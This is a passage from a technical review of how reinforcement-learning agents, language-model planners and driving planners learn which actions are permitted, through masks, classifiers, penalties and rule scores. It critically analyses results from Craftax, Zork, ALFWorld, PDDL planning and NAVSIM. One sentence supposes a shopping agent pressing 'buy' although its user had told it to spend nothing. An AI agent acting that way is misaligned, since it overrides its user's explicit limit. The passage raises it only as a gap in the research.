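The experiments used three kinds of network: a simple one with no memory; a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next; and a larger hybrid that included a transformer layer. The table gives average returns over four training runs. The highest possible return is 226 in Craftax and 22 in Craftax-Classic.

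| Network | Training | Craftax, true mask | Craftax, learned mask | Classic, true mask | Classic, learned mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No memory | No mask | 26.9 | 26.9 | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| No memory | Mask | 30.4 | −0.9 | 19.3 | −0.8 |
| No memory | Mask and classifier, focal loss | 24.6 | 13.7 | 19.4 | 15.3 |
| No memory | Mask and classifier, policy weighting | 28.7 | 28.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 |
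| Recurrent | No mask | 36.7 | 36.7 | 19.8 | 19.8 |
| Recurrent | Mask | 38.3 | −0.9 | 20.4 | −0.9 |
| Recurrent | Mask and classifier, focal loss | 39.2 | 27.5 | 20.3 | 14.8 |
| Recurrent | Mask and classifier, policy weighting | 38.1 | 36.4 | 20.5 | 20.4 |
| Hybrid | No mask | 43.9 | 43.9 | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Hybrid | Mask | 45.6 | −0.9 | 18.9 | −0.9 |
| Hybrid | Mask and classifier, focal loss | 45.0 | 21.2 | 19.0 | 17.6 |
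| Hybrid | Mask and classifier, policy weighting | 48.8 | 43.2 | 19.0 | 18.4 |

The paper's main claim is that the classifier lets an agent do without true masks, with a 2% lower return. The 2% is the difference between the hybrid agent's return of 43.2 with its learned mask and the 43.9 of an agent trained without a mask. But the agent trained without a mask had no permission labels, so the hybrid agent used labels and a classifier only to roughly match an agent that had learned from reward. Zabounidis and colleagues acknowledge that learned masks match training without a mask but do not exceed it. Across the three networks and two versions of Craftax, the policy-weighted agent with its learned mask did better than the agent trained without a mask in three cases and worse in three. Its clearest advantage was with the recurrent network in Craftax-Classic, where it scored 20.4 against 19.8.

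Even the 43.9 is slightly uncertain. The identical figures in both columns suggest that agents trained without a mask also played without one, but the text describes this score as achieved with true masks. If the text is right, the agent might have scored lower without them.

The hybrid agent's return was 48.8 with the true mask and 11% lower with the learned one. The classifier got about 99% of labels right, but each state has 43 labels, so about 35% of states would contain at least one error if errors were independent. Letting an invalid action through usually wastes a turn, but wrongly blocking "descend" can keep the agent on the same floor, which is the game's equivalent of over-refusal. Zabounidis and colleagues add that the policy had trained only with true masks, so the learned mask put it in an unfamiliar situation.

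The agents' returns depended heavily on how errors were weighted. In Craftax, the hybrid agent trained with focal loss scored 21.2 under its learned mask, about half its return with policy weighting. The other two networks showed the same pattern, as did all three in Craftax-Classic.

The classifier might also improve the policy when the true mask is still available, by giving it better features. In Craftax, training with policy weighting raised the hybrid network's return from 45.6 to 48.8, but the recurrent network's return barely changed and the simplest network's fell from 30.4 to 28.7, with large differences between runs. The benefit may therefore depend on the network. It could also come simply from having an extra training task, since no agent was trained on an equally rich task unrelated to validity.

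The most dramatic results in the table are the returns of about −0.9 for agents trained with a mask and no classifier. Zabounidis and colleagues attribute these returns to an encoder that never learned to recognise valid actions. A simpler explanation is that, according to their appendix, these agents had no trained classifier to supply the learned mask. The game subtracts 0.1 for each point of health lost, so an agent that lost nine points and achieved nothing would score −0.9. A meaningless mask that blocked most useful actions could have this effect on any policy. Huang and Ontañón's agents, which played with no mask, kept 43–84% of their return. The −0.9 returns are therefore weak evidence about how a mask-trained agent would behave without a mask.

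Masks sped up learning. In the MiniHack task, nearly every agent ended up close to the maximum return of 1, but the hybrid network needed 84% of the training to reach it without a mask and 63% with one. Adding the policy-weighted classifier to the mask made little difference, as the network then needed 65%.

### What the policy does without a mask

Zabounidis and colleagues did not report how the classifier affected the violation rate when neither mask was in place, so the returns don't show whether training on which actions are permitted made the policy itself follow the rules more reliably.

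The closest measurement was the probability that agents gave to "descend" in states where it was invalid. During the first 200 million steps, agents trained with only a mask gave it a probability of about 0.3–0.5 and relied on the mask to block it. Adding the classifier lowered that probability, so the permission labels affected the policy through the shared encoder. But this result covers only one of 43 actions, early in training.

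Another experiment in the appendix comes closer to testing the auxiliary loss alone. The researchers trained the hybrid network with the policy-weighted classifier but no mask. The classifier did not prevent the suppression, because the agent had seen too few staircases for the classifier to learn from them. The probability of "descend" when valid fell below 0.001 within 100 million steps. Between about 125 and 150 million steps, the feature correlation dropped from 0.75 to 0.3 and the probability rose above 0.1. By 400 million steps, the agent's return had caught up with that of the agents trained with a mask, and its classifier was about as accurate as one trained alongside a mask. The classifier may have sped up the recovery, but the agent trained with neither a mask nor a classifier also recovered eventually, and the appendix does not compare the two agents directly.

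An agent trained with penalties can reach a low violation rate without a permission classifier, at least when there are few actions. In *Diagnosing Constraint Awareness for Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning in MEC*, Sayegh, Al Housseini and colleagues trained agents to assign computing tasks from passing cars to one of up to five roadside servers. A choice was invalid if the server lacked capacity, or if the task had to move and was already on that server. One agent had a mask and the other received a penalty for each invalid choice. Their network and training settings were otherwise the same. The penalized agent's violation rate fell from a peak of about 65% to about 3%. The masked agent learned faster and reached a final reward of about 280, compared with 240–250 for the penalized agent.

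Sayegh and colleagues then changed which choices were valid, by reducing the servers' capacity or increasing demand beyond the levels in training. The penalized agent's performance fell less than the masked agent's. Inputs that determine validity, such as the servers' free capacity, accounted for 60% of the influence on the penalized agent's decisions, compared with 52% for the masked agent. This is a useful out-of-distribution test, but neither agent trained on permission labels as a separate task, so it can't show whether such training would have helped further. It does show that a fair test of permission supervision needs to include a well-tuned penalty for comparison.

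### Learning the feasible actions before the task

If a classifier only shares an encoder with the policy, its predictions may not affect which actions the policy chooses. *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by training the agent in two stages. First, a generator network learns to turn a state and a short list of numbers, z, into an action that satisfies the constraints. It is trained to produce every feasible action equally often when z is random. A second network then learns from reward which z to choose for the task, so all of its choices pass through the generator. The method suits continuous actions, such as changes in a robot's joint angles, which are too numerous for a mask to list. The generator learns by querying a program that checks feasibility, without acting in the environment.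 Theile, Bernardini and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning to Generate All Feasible Actions* that several tasks with the same constraints could share one generator.

Unlike Zabounidis and colleagues, Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues measured how often their agents broke the constraints. Their generator is part of the agent rather than a filter that checks its choices. In one experiment, an agent planned curved flight paths for an aircraft that could not stop or turn sharply, and any violation ended the episode. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent broke a constraint in every episode. The two-stage agent collected more targets and broke the constraints less often than the ordinary agent, an agent trained with an adjustable penalty, and an agent whose actions a program corrected to the nearest feasible point. On a robot arm with an exact feasibility checker, it also had fewer violations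 than the agent with corrected actions. The test problems had new random layouts but were of the same kind as those in training, so the results don't show how well the generator works on other kinds of problems.

The generator still produces some infeasible actions. If an aircraft can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, changing z gradually from one path to the other will produce some paths that hit the obstacle. A follow-up on drones, *Continuous World Coverage Path Planning for Fixed-Wing UAVs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), also expects far fewer infeasible actions but doesn't guarantee that there will be none. The agent's performance also depends on the quality of the labels. When the program checked only four points along each flight path, the two-stage agent did only slightly better than the ordinary one. Its performance improved greatly with more points, then levelled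 off at about 32.

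## Text-world agents and planners trained on preconditions and consequences

The Craftax agents learned from exact labels for all 43 actions in every state. Labels are harder to get in a text adventure. The player types commands such as "open mailbox", and a program called a parser either carries them out or rejects them with a message like "There are no trees to climb". Each response in effect labels one command as permitted or not permitted in one state, but the agent gets that label only after trying the command.

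Early text-game researchers trained agents on these replies. More recently, researchers have trained language models to predict what an action will change, or to check the conditions that must hold before it can happen. Most of these studies measured scores or task completion, so their evidence about invalid actions is often indirect.

### Filtering out commands the game rejects

Many early agents used deep Q-learning, which trains a deep Q-network (DQN) to estimate Q(s,a), the future reward to expect after taking action a in state s. The agent usually picks the action with the highest value. A rejected command earns nothing and leaves the game unchanged, so the agent can still take the best action on the next turn. The rejected command is therefore worth γ times as much as the best action, where γ is the discount for each step of delay. If γ is 0.99 and the best action is worth 1, the rejected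 command is worth 0.99. A network needs a lot of experience to learn such a small difference, as Seurin, Preux and Pietquin (2019) point out in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*.

Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues (2018) estimate in *Learn What Not to Learn* that the number of attempts wasted on each useless command can grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ)⁵. That factor is ten billion when γ is 0.99, but only about 3,000 when γ is 0.8, the value they used to train their agents.

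Their solution was to train a second network, the action-elimination network, to predict which commands the game would reject. They tested it on Zork, a text adventure from the late 1970s. The second network acted as a learned action mask. It shared no encoder with the DQN, so the permission labels could not change the features that the DQN used.

The mask allowed for uncertainty by blocking a command only if the predicted chance of rejection, minus a margin for error, was above 0.6. For example, if the prediction was 0.9, a margin of 0.2 gave 0.7 and the command was blocked, while a margin of 0.4 gave 0.5 and it stayed available. Commands the agent had rarely tried had wide margins, so the mask was less likely to block a useful one by mistake. Zahavy and colleagues prove that such a mask will, with high probability, never block a valid command if the chance of rejection is a linear function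 of the network's features. In practice, that condition holds only approximately.

In one test, the agent had to find a troll by choosing from 15 necessary commands and 200 commands for taking objects, most of them irrelevant. With the learned mask, it did much better than an ordinary DQN and about as well as an agent that had only 35 relevant commands. In the full game, the agent's best score in each run averaged 39 of 350 points after a million steps when it chose from 131 commands listed in a guide to solving the game, and 16 points when it chose from 1,227 commands.

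The mask evidently sped up learning, but an agent could score as well in Zork without one. *Comprehensible Context-driven Text Game Playing* (2019) reports a score of 40 after a million steps with no action elimination. In *Algorithmic Improvements for Deep Reinforcement Learning applied to Interactive Fiction* (2019), every agent got stuck at the fight with the troll, at about 35 points, so scores in this range depend heavily on that one puzzle.

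Zahavy and colleagues did not test the DQN with the mask removed. The DQN gets no new experience of a command once the mask blocks it, so it may well have had the same weakness as Huang and Ontañón's mask-trained agents.

### Lowering the value of forbidden actions

Seurin and colleagues left every action available and used the labels to change the DQN's values. Their auxiliary loss, which they call the frontier loss, applies whenever the agent has tried an action a⁻ and the environment has rejected it:

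J = Q(s,a⁻) − min [Q(s,a) − m]

The minimum is over the valid actions a, and m is a margin, which they set to 0.1. Suppose two valid actions have values of 0.5 and 0.7 and the rejected action has a value of 0.6. The lowest valid value minus the margin is 0.4, so the rejected action's value is 0.2 too high. Training lowers the rejected action's value and raises the lowest valid one until the rejected action is at least 0.1 below it.

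The agent has to know which actions are valid to calculate the minimum, but in most states it has tried only one. Seurin and colleagues therefore trained a separate classifier to predict which of the other actions are valid. The classifier's errors do less harm than errors in a mask would, because the loss only lowers the values of actions that the environment actually rejected.

The loss also trains the agent to rate every rejected action below the worst valid one. This is wrong as an estimate of reward, since a valid action may lead to a dead end while a rejected one only wastes a turn. The ranking makes more sense for the systems Seurin and colleagues had in mind, such as robots with safety controllers that intercept dangerous commands, because those agents should not attempt the actions that get rejected.

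The agent with the frontier loss succeeded more often and took fewer forbidden actions than an ordinary DQN in both a maze and a small text game. The maze had rooms of five colours and 15 actions, only three of which worked in any given room. The ordinary DQN reached the exit about 20% of the time and kept repeating forbidden actions. The text game had three rooms and 46 possible commands, and the ordinary DQN solved it about half the time.

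This is direct evidence that permission labels can reduce violations in an agent that acts without a mask. But Seurin and colleagues counted forbidden actions, not their share of all choices, and an agent that finishes a game sooner has fewer chances to break the rules. They also made these counts during training, in the same kinds of rooms the agents were learning from. They did not compare the loss with a simple penalty for each rejected action, which worked well for Sayegh and colleagues.

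### Valid commands as targets for the policy

A list of 46 or even 1,227 commands covers little of what a player can type. *Graph Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Natural Language Action Spaces* (Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht, 2020) introduced KG-A2C, an agent that composes its own commands. It picks one of 237 templates, such as "put _ in _", and fills the blanks from Zork's 697-word vocabulary, which allows about 115 million combinations. As it explores, it records objects and places in a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as "the mailbox is in front of the house".

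Software for running these games can identify the commands that would change the game in the current state. Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht labeled a template valid if at least one of these commands used it. Their auxiliary loss trained the policy to give valid templates high probability and the others low probability. Like Badanin's penalty in chess, it acted on the policy's outputs, with no separate classifier.

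A similar loss applied to the words that fill the blanks, but its labels were much cruder because any word in the agent's knowledge graph counted as valid. In front of the house in Zork, "open" is a valid template because the player can open the mailbox, and "house" is in the graph, so the training favours both parts of "open house" whether or not the game accepts the whole command.

To isolate the effect of the labels, Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht trained a version of the agent without access to the valid commands. It scored 0 in Zork, while the full agent scored 34 after the same number of steps. Removing the knowledge graph made little difference to the final score, so the labels mattered far more than the graph. However, removing the labels also extended the agent's entropy bonus from valid commands to all 115 million commands, which encouraged it to try commands that mostly do nothing.

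The experiment measured score, not how many commands the game rejected. The 100-step limit on each game counted only valid commands, because agents that often produced invalid ones would otherwise have made little progress. KG-A2C could therefore make any number of invalid attempts without using up its steps.

A transcript in the paper suggests that the trained agent was still bad at predicting which commands were possible. In a forest with only trees in view, it gave "open" a 49% probability as the template and "window" a 70% probability as the object, though it happened to go east instead. This is only one game, but it shows that an agent can need permission labels to score at all and still put much of its probability on impossible commands.

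### Learning what actions do

Permission labels indicate whether a command works, but not what it changes. In *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict those changes. This resembles the next-position task that Kim, Sheng and colleagues gave their chess models, but here the examples came from the agent's own attempts at its task.

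The main test environment was ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. The agent reads a description of its surroundings, chooses an action and reads the result. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses these records only to work out which actions led to success. Lu and colleagues' method, PaW, also trains the same model to predict the text that followed each action. The total loss is

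L = L_RL + λ·L_WM

where L_RL is the reinforcement learning loss and L_WM measures the errors in the predicted text. The weight λ is one minus the average reward as a share of the maximum. If two of eight attempts at a chore succeed, for example, λ is about 0.75, and it falls towards zero as the agent masters the chore. After training, the agent simply chooses actions and makes no predictions.

The form of the prediction loss mattered because some of the text is unpredictable, such as the product codes in WebShop, a simulated online shop that served as the second test environment. The usual cross-entropy loss produces the largest gradients when the model gives the correct token a low probability. If that probability is 0.001, the gradient on the token's logit has a size of 0.999. PaW's loss reduces this to about 0.001, so training puts little weight on memorizing codes. The loss also ignores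 tokens that the model already predicts with a probability above 0.2, and uses only the 75% of actions about which the policy was least certain.

The table gives the share of tasks completed by a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning only | 70.0% | 60.6% |
| With true consequences (PaW) | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| With shuffled consequences | 72.2% | 61.2% |
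| With random text | 69.8% | 60.8% |
| With true consequences and ordinary cross-entropy | 68.5% | 57.2% |

Lu and colleagues used runs with corrupted data to test whether PaW helped because of what it taught or just because it added an objective. In the shuffled version, they kept the same actions and results but paired them wrongly, so the model still practised on text from the environment but couldn't learn what each action did. Success in ALFWorld was 2.2 points above ordinary reinforcement learning with the shuffled pairs, compared with 7.9 points with the correct ones. Most of the gain therefore came from learning the actions' true consequences.

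Shuffled pairs are an imperfect control because they teach the model false consequences, which might do some harm. Random text had almost no effect, which makes serious harm less likely. The 2.2-point gain from shuffled data may be chance, since the results are averages of three runs and the standard deviation between runs in ALFWorld was 4.2 points without PaW and 2.7 with it.

PaW also helped in new situations. In ALFWorld environments not used in training, it raised success from 66.7% to 76.3%, a slightly larger gain than in familiar ones. When Lu and colleagues tested the ALFWorld-trained agents on WebShop, PaW raised success from 5.7% to 10.8%. The benefit was smaller for stronger agents. With a 7-billion-parameter model and a better reinforcement learning algorithm, PaW raised success in ALFWorld only from 90.8% to 91.8%.

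Lu and colleagues also tested whether the models had learned the consequences of actions. Given an action and eight possible results, the original model picked the right one 28% of the time. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it did so only 22% of the time, although its success at the chores had risen from about 4% to 70%. PaW raised the figure to 42%. An agent can evidently get much better at choosing actions without getting better at predicting their results. Training models directly on prediction can improve their accuracy much more. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), it rose from 16.8% to 76.2% in ALFWorld, though on a different test.

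None of these results shows that PaW made agents break fewer rules. Its prompts listed the actions available at each step, so the agents did not have to work out what was possible. Every agent also lost a small amount of reward for each invalid action. Lu and colleagues reported task completion but not the rate of invalid actions.

Learning to predict consequences may also not teach an agent to avoid actions that work but are forbidden. A shopping agent could correctly predict that pressing "buy" will complete a purchase without taking into account that its user had told it to spend nothing.

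### One step in Blocksworld

Planning software makes the link between permissions and consequences explicit. In the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for planning problems, every action has preconditions, which must be true before the action can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A domain is a set of actions and the kinds of facts they involve. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when it is taken and the goal is satisfied after the last action.

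Without special training, language models often choose actions that aren't possible in the current state. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) tested four models on problems that needed 2 to 30 actions. The most common failure was an action with unmet preconditions, and agents often acted without inspecting the current state even when they could have. More elaborate prompting cost up to 20 to 30 times as much without improving average success.

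In *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, Verma, La and colleagues (2025) trained models to check preconditions in writing. One of their examples comes from Blocksworld, a classic domain in which a robot hand stacks blocks. Block C is on block B, and A is on the table next to them. The goal is to put A on top of C. The model proposes to pick up A and goes through the facts:

| Fact | Before | Required for picking up A | After |
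| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C is on B | True | No | True |
| B is on the table | True | No | True |
| Nothing is on C | True | No | True |
| A is on the table | True | Yes | False |
| A is clear (free to pick up) | True | Yes | False |
| The hand is empty | True | Yes | False |
| The hand is holding A | False | No | True |

All three preconditions hold, so the action is allowed. To get the new state, the model removes the facts that the action makes false and adds the ones it makes true:

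new state = (old state − deleted facts) + added facts

The next action, stacking A on C, requires that the hand is holding A and that nothing is on C. Both are now true. Stacking A first would have been invalid because the hand was empty.

Whether an action is permitted therefore depends on the consequences of earlier actions. A model that fails to track that picking up A fills the hand may predict that it can also pick up C, even if it has correctly learned the rule for picking up blocks.

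### Training on preconditions

In the first of two training phases, Verma and colleagues gave a model a problem with a plan and trained it to explain whether each action was valid. Some plans were deliberately wrong, with unmet preconditions, incorrectly applied effects, or a goal that was never reached. The explanations are text labels for whether actions are permitted, mixed with labels for consequences and goals.

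In the second phase, the model wrote its own plans, with the state before and after every action. VAL, a program that checks PDDL plans exactly, then found the errors, and the model trained on the results. This cycle ran up to 15 times.

Each cycle used two losses. The loss for the reasoning steps counted the facts the model got wrong in each new state and added a penalty for errors VAL found. A wrong fact added 1 to this loss and an unmet precondition added 0.1, so it weighted consequences far more heavily than permissions. The loss for the finished plan penalized invalid plans and trained the model to predict whether its plan was valid.

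The researchers tested the models on 100 problems in each of three domains. Logistics involves moving packages by truck and plane. Mystery Blocksworld has the same structure as Blocksworld but replaces the meaningful names with obscure ones, so a model can't rely on what it knows about words like "stack". The table gives the share of plans from Meta's Llama-3-8B that were valid. All second-phase results are for 15 cycles.

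| Training | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Logistics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28% | 1% | 11% |
| First phase only | 78% | 32% | 23% |
| Second phase only, detailed feedback | 72% | 17% | 45% |
| Both phases, simple feedback | 89% | 49% | 72% |
| Both phases, detailed feedback | 94% | 64% | 79% |

GPT-4 ended up with similar results, at 91%, 59% and 78%.

A valid plan must obey every precondition and reach the goal, so these figures combine rule-following with task success. Since 94% of the fully trained model's Blocksworld plans were valid, at most 6% contained an action with an unmet precondition. The upper limits are 36% for Mystery Blocksworld and 21% for Logistics. For the untrained model, the upper limit in Blocksworld is 72%, but the true figure could be much lower, because some of its invalid plans may have met every precondition and only missed the goal. We therefore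 don't know how far violations fell.

The result for Mystery Blocksworld is impressive because the untrained model almost never succeeded there. But the trained model still scored 30 points lower than in ordinary Blocksworld, which has the same rules under different names, so it evidently relied partly on the names.

Comparing the second phase alone with both phases gives the best estimate of what the explanations added, since both versions had the same detailed feedback. Adding the first phase raised the share of valid plans by 22 percentage points in Blocksworld, 47 in Mystery Blocksworld and 34 in Logistics. But the first phase also showed the model many correct plans. Verma and colleagues did not train a version on those plans without the explanations, so some of the gain may have come from the plans themselves.

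VAL's contribution is similarly hard to isolate, because no version went through the second phase without it. During the test, VAL only marked the finished plans, so the trained models produced them without a mask or a chance to correct them. During training, VAL's detailed feedback included the unmet precondition and a suggested repair, such as making sure that the hand was holding A. Models trained with this feedback scored 5 to 15 points higher than those trained with the simple feedback. Since the simple feedback also marked each action as valid or invalid, the comparison measures the value of explaining an error, not the value of permission labels.

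Verma and colleagues conclude that their method improves planning in general because it helped in all three domains. However, their training examples include Blocksworld problems, so that result shows that the model could solve new problems in a familiar domain. To show that it had learned to check preconditions in general, they would have needed to test it on a domain left out of training.

### Legal plans that go nowhere

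Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) did run such a test in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, with models that learned mainly from demonstrations. They took Qwen3-1.7B, another small model, and trained it on problems and correct plans from ten PDDL domains, with 40,000 examples split between training and validation. The model produced valid plans for 82.9% of new problems in those domains, but for none of the 500 problems in two unfamiliar domains.

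In the new domains, the model failed mostly because it repeated itself or took actions that brought it no closer to the goal. When Belcamino and colleagues examined the plans, they found relatively few violations of preconditions. They did not count the violations, so this is weaker evidence than the main result. Still, it suggests that a model can learn from correct plans alone to satisfy preconditions it has never seen before, at least when the prompt states them. It also shows that the share of valid plans can be a misleading measure of rule-following.

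Belcamino and colleagues also tested how much names mattered by giving every action, object and fact a new arbitrary name in each problem, in both training and testing. The average share of valid plans fell from 82.9% to 71.4%, but results varied widely between domains. The share rose from 90% to 100% in Blocksworld and fell from 98% to zero in a domain about scheduling maintenance. Part of the drop may have occurred because names were no longer consistent between problems, rather than because they had lost their meaning.

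Another version used VAL's verdicts as rewards. After a short period of imitation, the model received 1 for a valid plan, 0.1 for a legal plan that missed the goal, and −0.1 for a plan with an unmet precondition. In the familiar domains, it produced valid plans 78.1% of the time, compared with 72.2% for a model that used the same compact plan format but trained for longer and only by imitation. It still produced no valid plans in the unfamiliar domains, where the penalty for unmet preconditions could do little because the model's main problem was reaching the goal.

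## Driving planners trained to predict traffic-rule scores

A car can usually complete a forbidden manoeuvre, unlike a player whose command a text game rejects, so permission labels have to come from a program that checks whether each manoeuvre is allowed. Several research groups have used such programs to train planners, which are networks that take in sensor data and output the path a car should follow for the next few seconds.

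### What recordings of human driving leave out

Most planners learn by imitating recordings of good human drivers, who rarely break rules or have to recover from serious mistakes. If a planner drifts half a metre towards the kerb, it enters a situation the recordings barely cover. Its next prediction is more likely to be wrong, and the errors accumulate.

The usual imitation loss also measures distance from the human's path, which is a poor guide to what is permitted. In *DriveDPO*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that stopping two metres earlier than the human did behind a braking car is safe, while stopping two metres later may cause a crash. A squared-error loss penalises both equally.

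In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) smoothly bent and stretched the human driver's recorded path in about 100,000 scenes to test similar paths. A simulator gave 49% of these variations a perfect score and 34% a score of zero, which generally means that the car hit something or left the drivable area. The researchers deliberately kept both successes and failures, so the exact percentages depend on their search, but the results show that a small deviation can turn a permitted path into a forbidden one.

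### The extra losses in ChauffeurNet

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) of the self-driving car company Waymo trained a planner on about 26 million examples, or 60 days of continuous driving. Its input was a top-down view of lanes, traffic lights and other road users. When trained by imitation alone, the planner got stuck behind parked cars or hit them.

To show the planner mistakes, the researchers shifted the middle of some recorded paths by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve back to the original path. Some of the new paths hit other cars or left the road, which never happened in the recordings. A collision loss then penalized the planner for predicting that it would occupy the same space as another road user:

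L_collision = (1/N)·Σ B(x,y)·O(x,y)

Here B is the predicted probability that the car covers a pixel, O is 1 if another road user occupies that pixel and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of pixels. A similar loss penalized leaving the road. Both losses apply to the planner's own output, like Badanin's penalty in chess. Two auxiliary losses also trained the shared encoder to predict where the road was and where other road users would go.

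Bansal and colleagues compared five versions of the planner, using 20 simulated scenarios of each type. All five stopped for red lights and stop signs, but they differed in harder situations. With a parked car in the way, the imitation-only version crashed about half the time. Neither adding the altered paths nor adding the extra losses helped. Collisions fell to 10% only when the researchers also switched off the imitation losses for a random half of the training examples. From a bad starting position, the imitation-only version never recovered. Adding the altered paths raised recovery to about half, and the planner recovered every time only after the researchers reduced the influence of imitation.

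The likely reason is that the losses conflicted, since the imitation losses also trained the planner to copy the altered paths, including those that ran into cars. With 20 scenarios per type, small differences are weak evidence. The ablation also added the penalties and the auxiliary losses together, so we can't tell which of them mattered. The planner with less imitation also drove too aggressively in two scenarios, where it tried to pass a slow car and grazed the edge of the road.

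### Scoring thousands of candidate paths

In *Hydra-MDP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the rules to label many possible paths in each scene. They first sampled 700,000 paths from a database of real driving, grouped them into 8,192 clusters, and used the centre of each cluster as a four-second candidate path. The planner always picks one of these candidates, much as the chess networks picked one of 1,968 moves.

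A simulator then ran all 8,192 candidates in every training scene, using the true positions of the road and other road users. It scored each candidate on avoiding collisions, staying on drivable ground, keeping a safe time to collision, comfort and progress. The first two scores are permission labels, and comfort and progress measure quality.

The planner takes only camera images and laser scans as input, and a shared encoder turns them into features. One output gives each candidate an imitation score, trained with a target proportional to e^(−d²), where d is the candidate's distance from the human's path. Separate outputs predict the simulator's scores. If two candidates are equally far from the human's path but only one clips a parked car, they have the same imitation target but different collision labels (1 and 0).

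To choose a path, the planner combines its predictions into a cost and picks the candidate with the lowest:

cost = −[w₁·ln(imitation) + w₂·ln(no collision) + w₃·ln(drivable) + w₄·ln(5·time to collision + 2·comfort + 5·progress)]

The weights can change which candidate the planner picks. Suppose candidate A has an imitation score of 0.02 and a 30% predicted chance of staying on drivable ground, while candidate B has an imitation score of 0.005 and a 95% chance. Their other predictions are equal. If every weight is 1, these two terms add up to 5.12 for A and 5.35 for B, and the planner picks A because its total is lower. With w₁ = 0.05 and w₃ = 0.5, which are within the ranges that Li, Wang and colleagues found best, the totals are 0.80 for A and 0.29 for B, so the planner picks B.

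### Compliance, progress and comfort

The researchers tested Hydra-MDP on *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark built from recordings of real driving. The planner sees a scene once and commits to a four-second path. A simulator then drives that path while the other road users move exactly as they did in the recording. The overall score for one scene is

no collision × drivable × (5·progress + 5·time to collision + 2·comfort)/12

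A path that leaves the road therefore scores zero, however comfortable it is. The table compares Hydra-MDP with a planner that had the same candidates, perception network and imitation loss but no rule scores. All figures are averages out of 100.

| Measure | Imitation only | With rule scores | With tuned weights | With progress score too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No at-fault collision | 97.2 | 97.9 | 98.1 | 98.3 |
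| Drivable ground | 89.1 | 91.7 | 96.1 | 96.0 |
| Time to collision | 91.6 | 92.9 | 93.9 | 94.6 |
| Progress | 76.0 | 77.6 | 77.8 | 78.7 |
| Comfort | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Overall | 80.9 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 86.5 |

The clearest gain was in compliance. The planner left the drivable area in 4.0% of scenes, down from 10.9%, while its collision score rose by only 1.1 points. Progress also rose slightly, even before the planner had trained on progress, so the gain in compliance did not come from driving timidly.

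Giving each rule its own label also mattered. When Li, Wang and colleagues trained the planner to predict only the overall score, it scored 80.2, slightly below imitation alone. They attribute this to the overall score's irregular distribution.

### Traffic lights and driving direction

*Hydra-MDP++* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended the method with training scores for obeying traffic lights, driving in the right direction and staying within half a metre of the lane's centre line. The next table shows its results with a small and a large image encoder, alongside those of Transfuser, a planner trained by imitation.

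| Measure | Transfuser | Small, old scores | Small, new scores | Large, old scores | Large, new scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic lights | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Driving direction | 98.3 | 97.5 | 98.9 | 97.8 | 99.1 |
| Lane keeping | 67.6 | 65.5 | 67.2 | 67.6 | 70.1 |
| Drivable ground | 92.8 | 96.0 | 96.5 | 98.6 | 97.8 |
| Progress | 78.4 | 80.4 | 79.2 | 85.7 | 84.0 |

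The planners had already learned to obey traffic lights in these scenes through imitation, so there was little left for permission labels to improve. This rule may also be easy to follow in these scenes because the planner's input includes the car's current speed and acceleration. If the car is already braking, that is a strong clue to what the human driver did next. Bansal and colleagues describe the same problem with stop signs: a planner can learn to stop only when its past motion shows that it is already slowing down.

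Training on the old scores did not help the small planner follow rules that those scores left out. It stayed on drivable ground more often than Transfuser but did slightly worse on driving direction and lane keeping. Performance on both improved when training included labels for them, but progress fell by one to two points. Similarly, training Marosi and Antal's chess model to respond to one kind of check did not teach it to respond to another.

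### Starting from an unfamiliar position

The second version of NAVSIM tests planners in situations that the human driver never reached. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025, *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*) reconstructed recorded scenes in three dimensions and rendered what the cameras would have shown from up to two metres to either side of the human's position, and from further forward or back along the road. Other vehicles react to the planner's car. The researchers discarded starting positions that broke a rule, so that planners aren't penalised for where they start.

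Rao and colleagues give separate results for 450 original scenes and 5,462 rendered ones. Their planner, DriveSTA, generates 64 candidate paths for each scene and picks one based on its predicted scores. DrivoR, from Kirby, Boulch and colleagues' *Driving on Registers* (2026), works similarly. The "Scale" versions also trained on more than 100,000 synthetic scenes. Each cell gives the score in the original scenes, then in the rendered ones.

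| Planner | No at-fault collision | Drivable ground | Driving direction | Traffic lights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DrivoR | 98.8 → 90.2 | 95.1 → 88.4 | 98.9 → 91.9 | 100 → 98.6 |
| DrivoR-Scale | 99.1 → 92.3 | 98.2 → 91.6 | 99.3 → 97.3 | 99.8 → 99.1 |
| DriveSTA | 99.2 → 89.7 | 97.3 → 87.3 | 99.9 → 93.6 | 99.8 → 98.9 |
| DriveSTA-Scale | 99.1 → 94.4 | 98.2 → 92.0 | 99.9 → 96.9 | 99.3 → 98.9 |

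Training on rule scores evidently did not make compliance robust. DriveSTA left drivable ground in 2.7% of the original scenes and 12.7% of the rendered ones. Adding synthetic scenes to the training reduced the rate in rendered scenes to 8.0%. Both versions trained on the same kinds of scores, so the improvement came from the wider range of situations.

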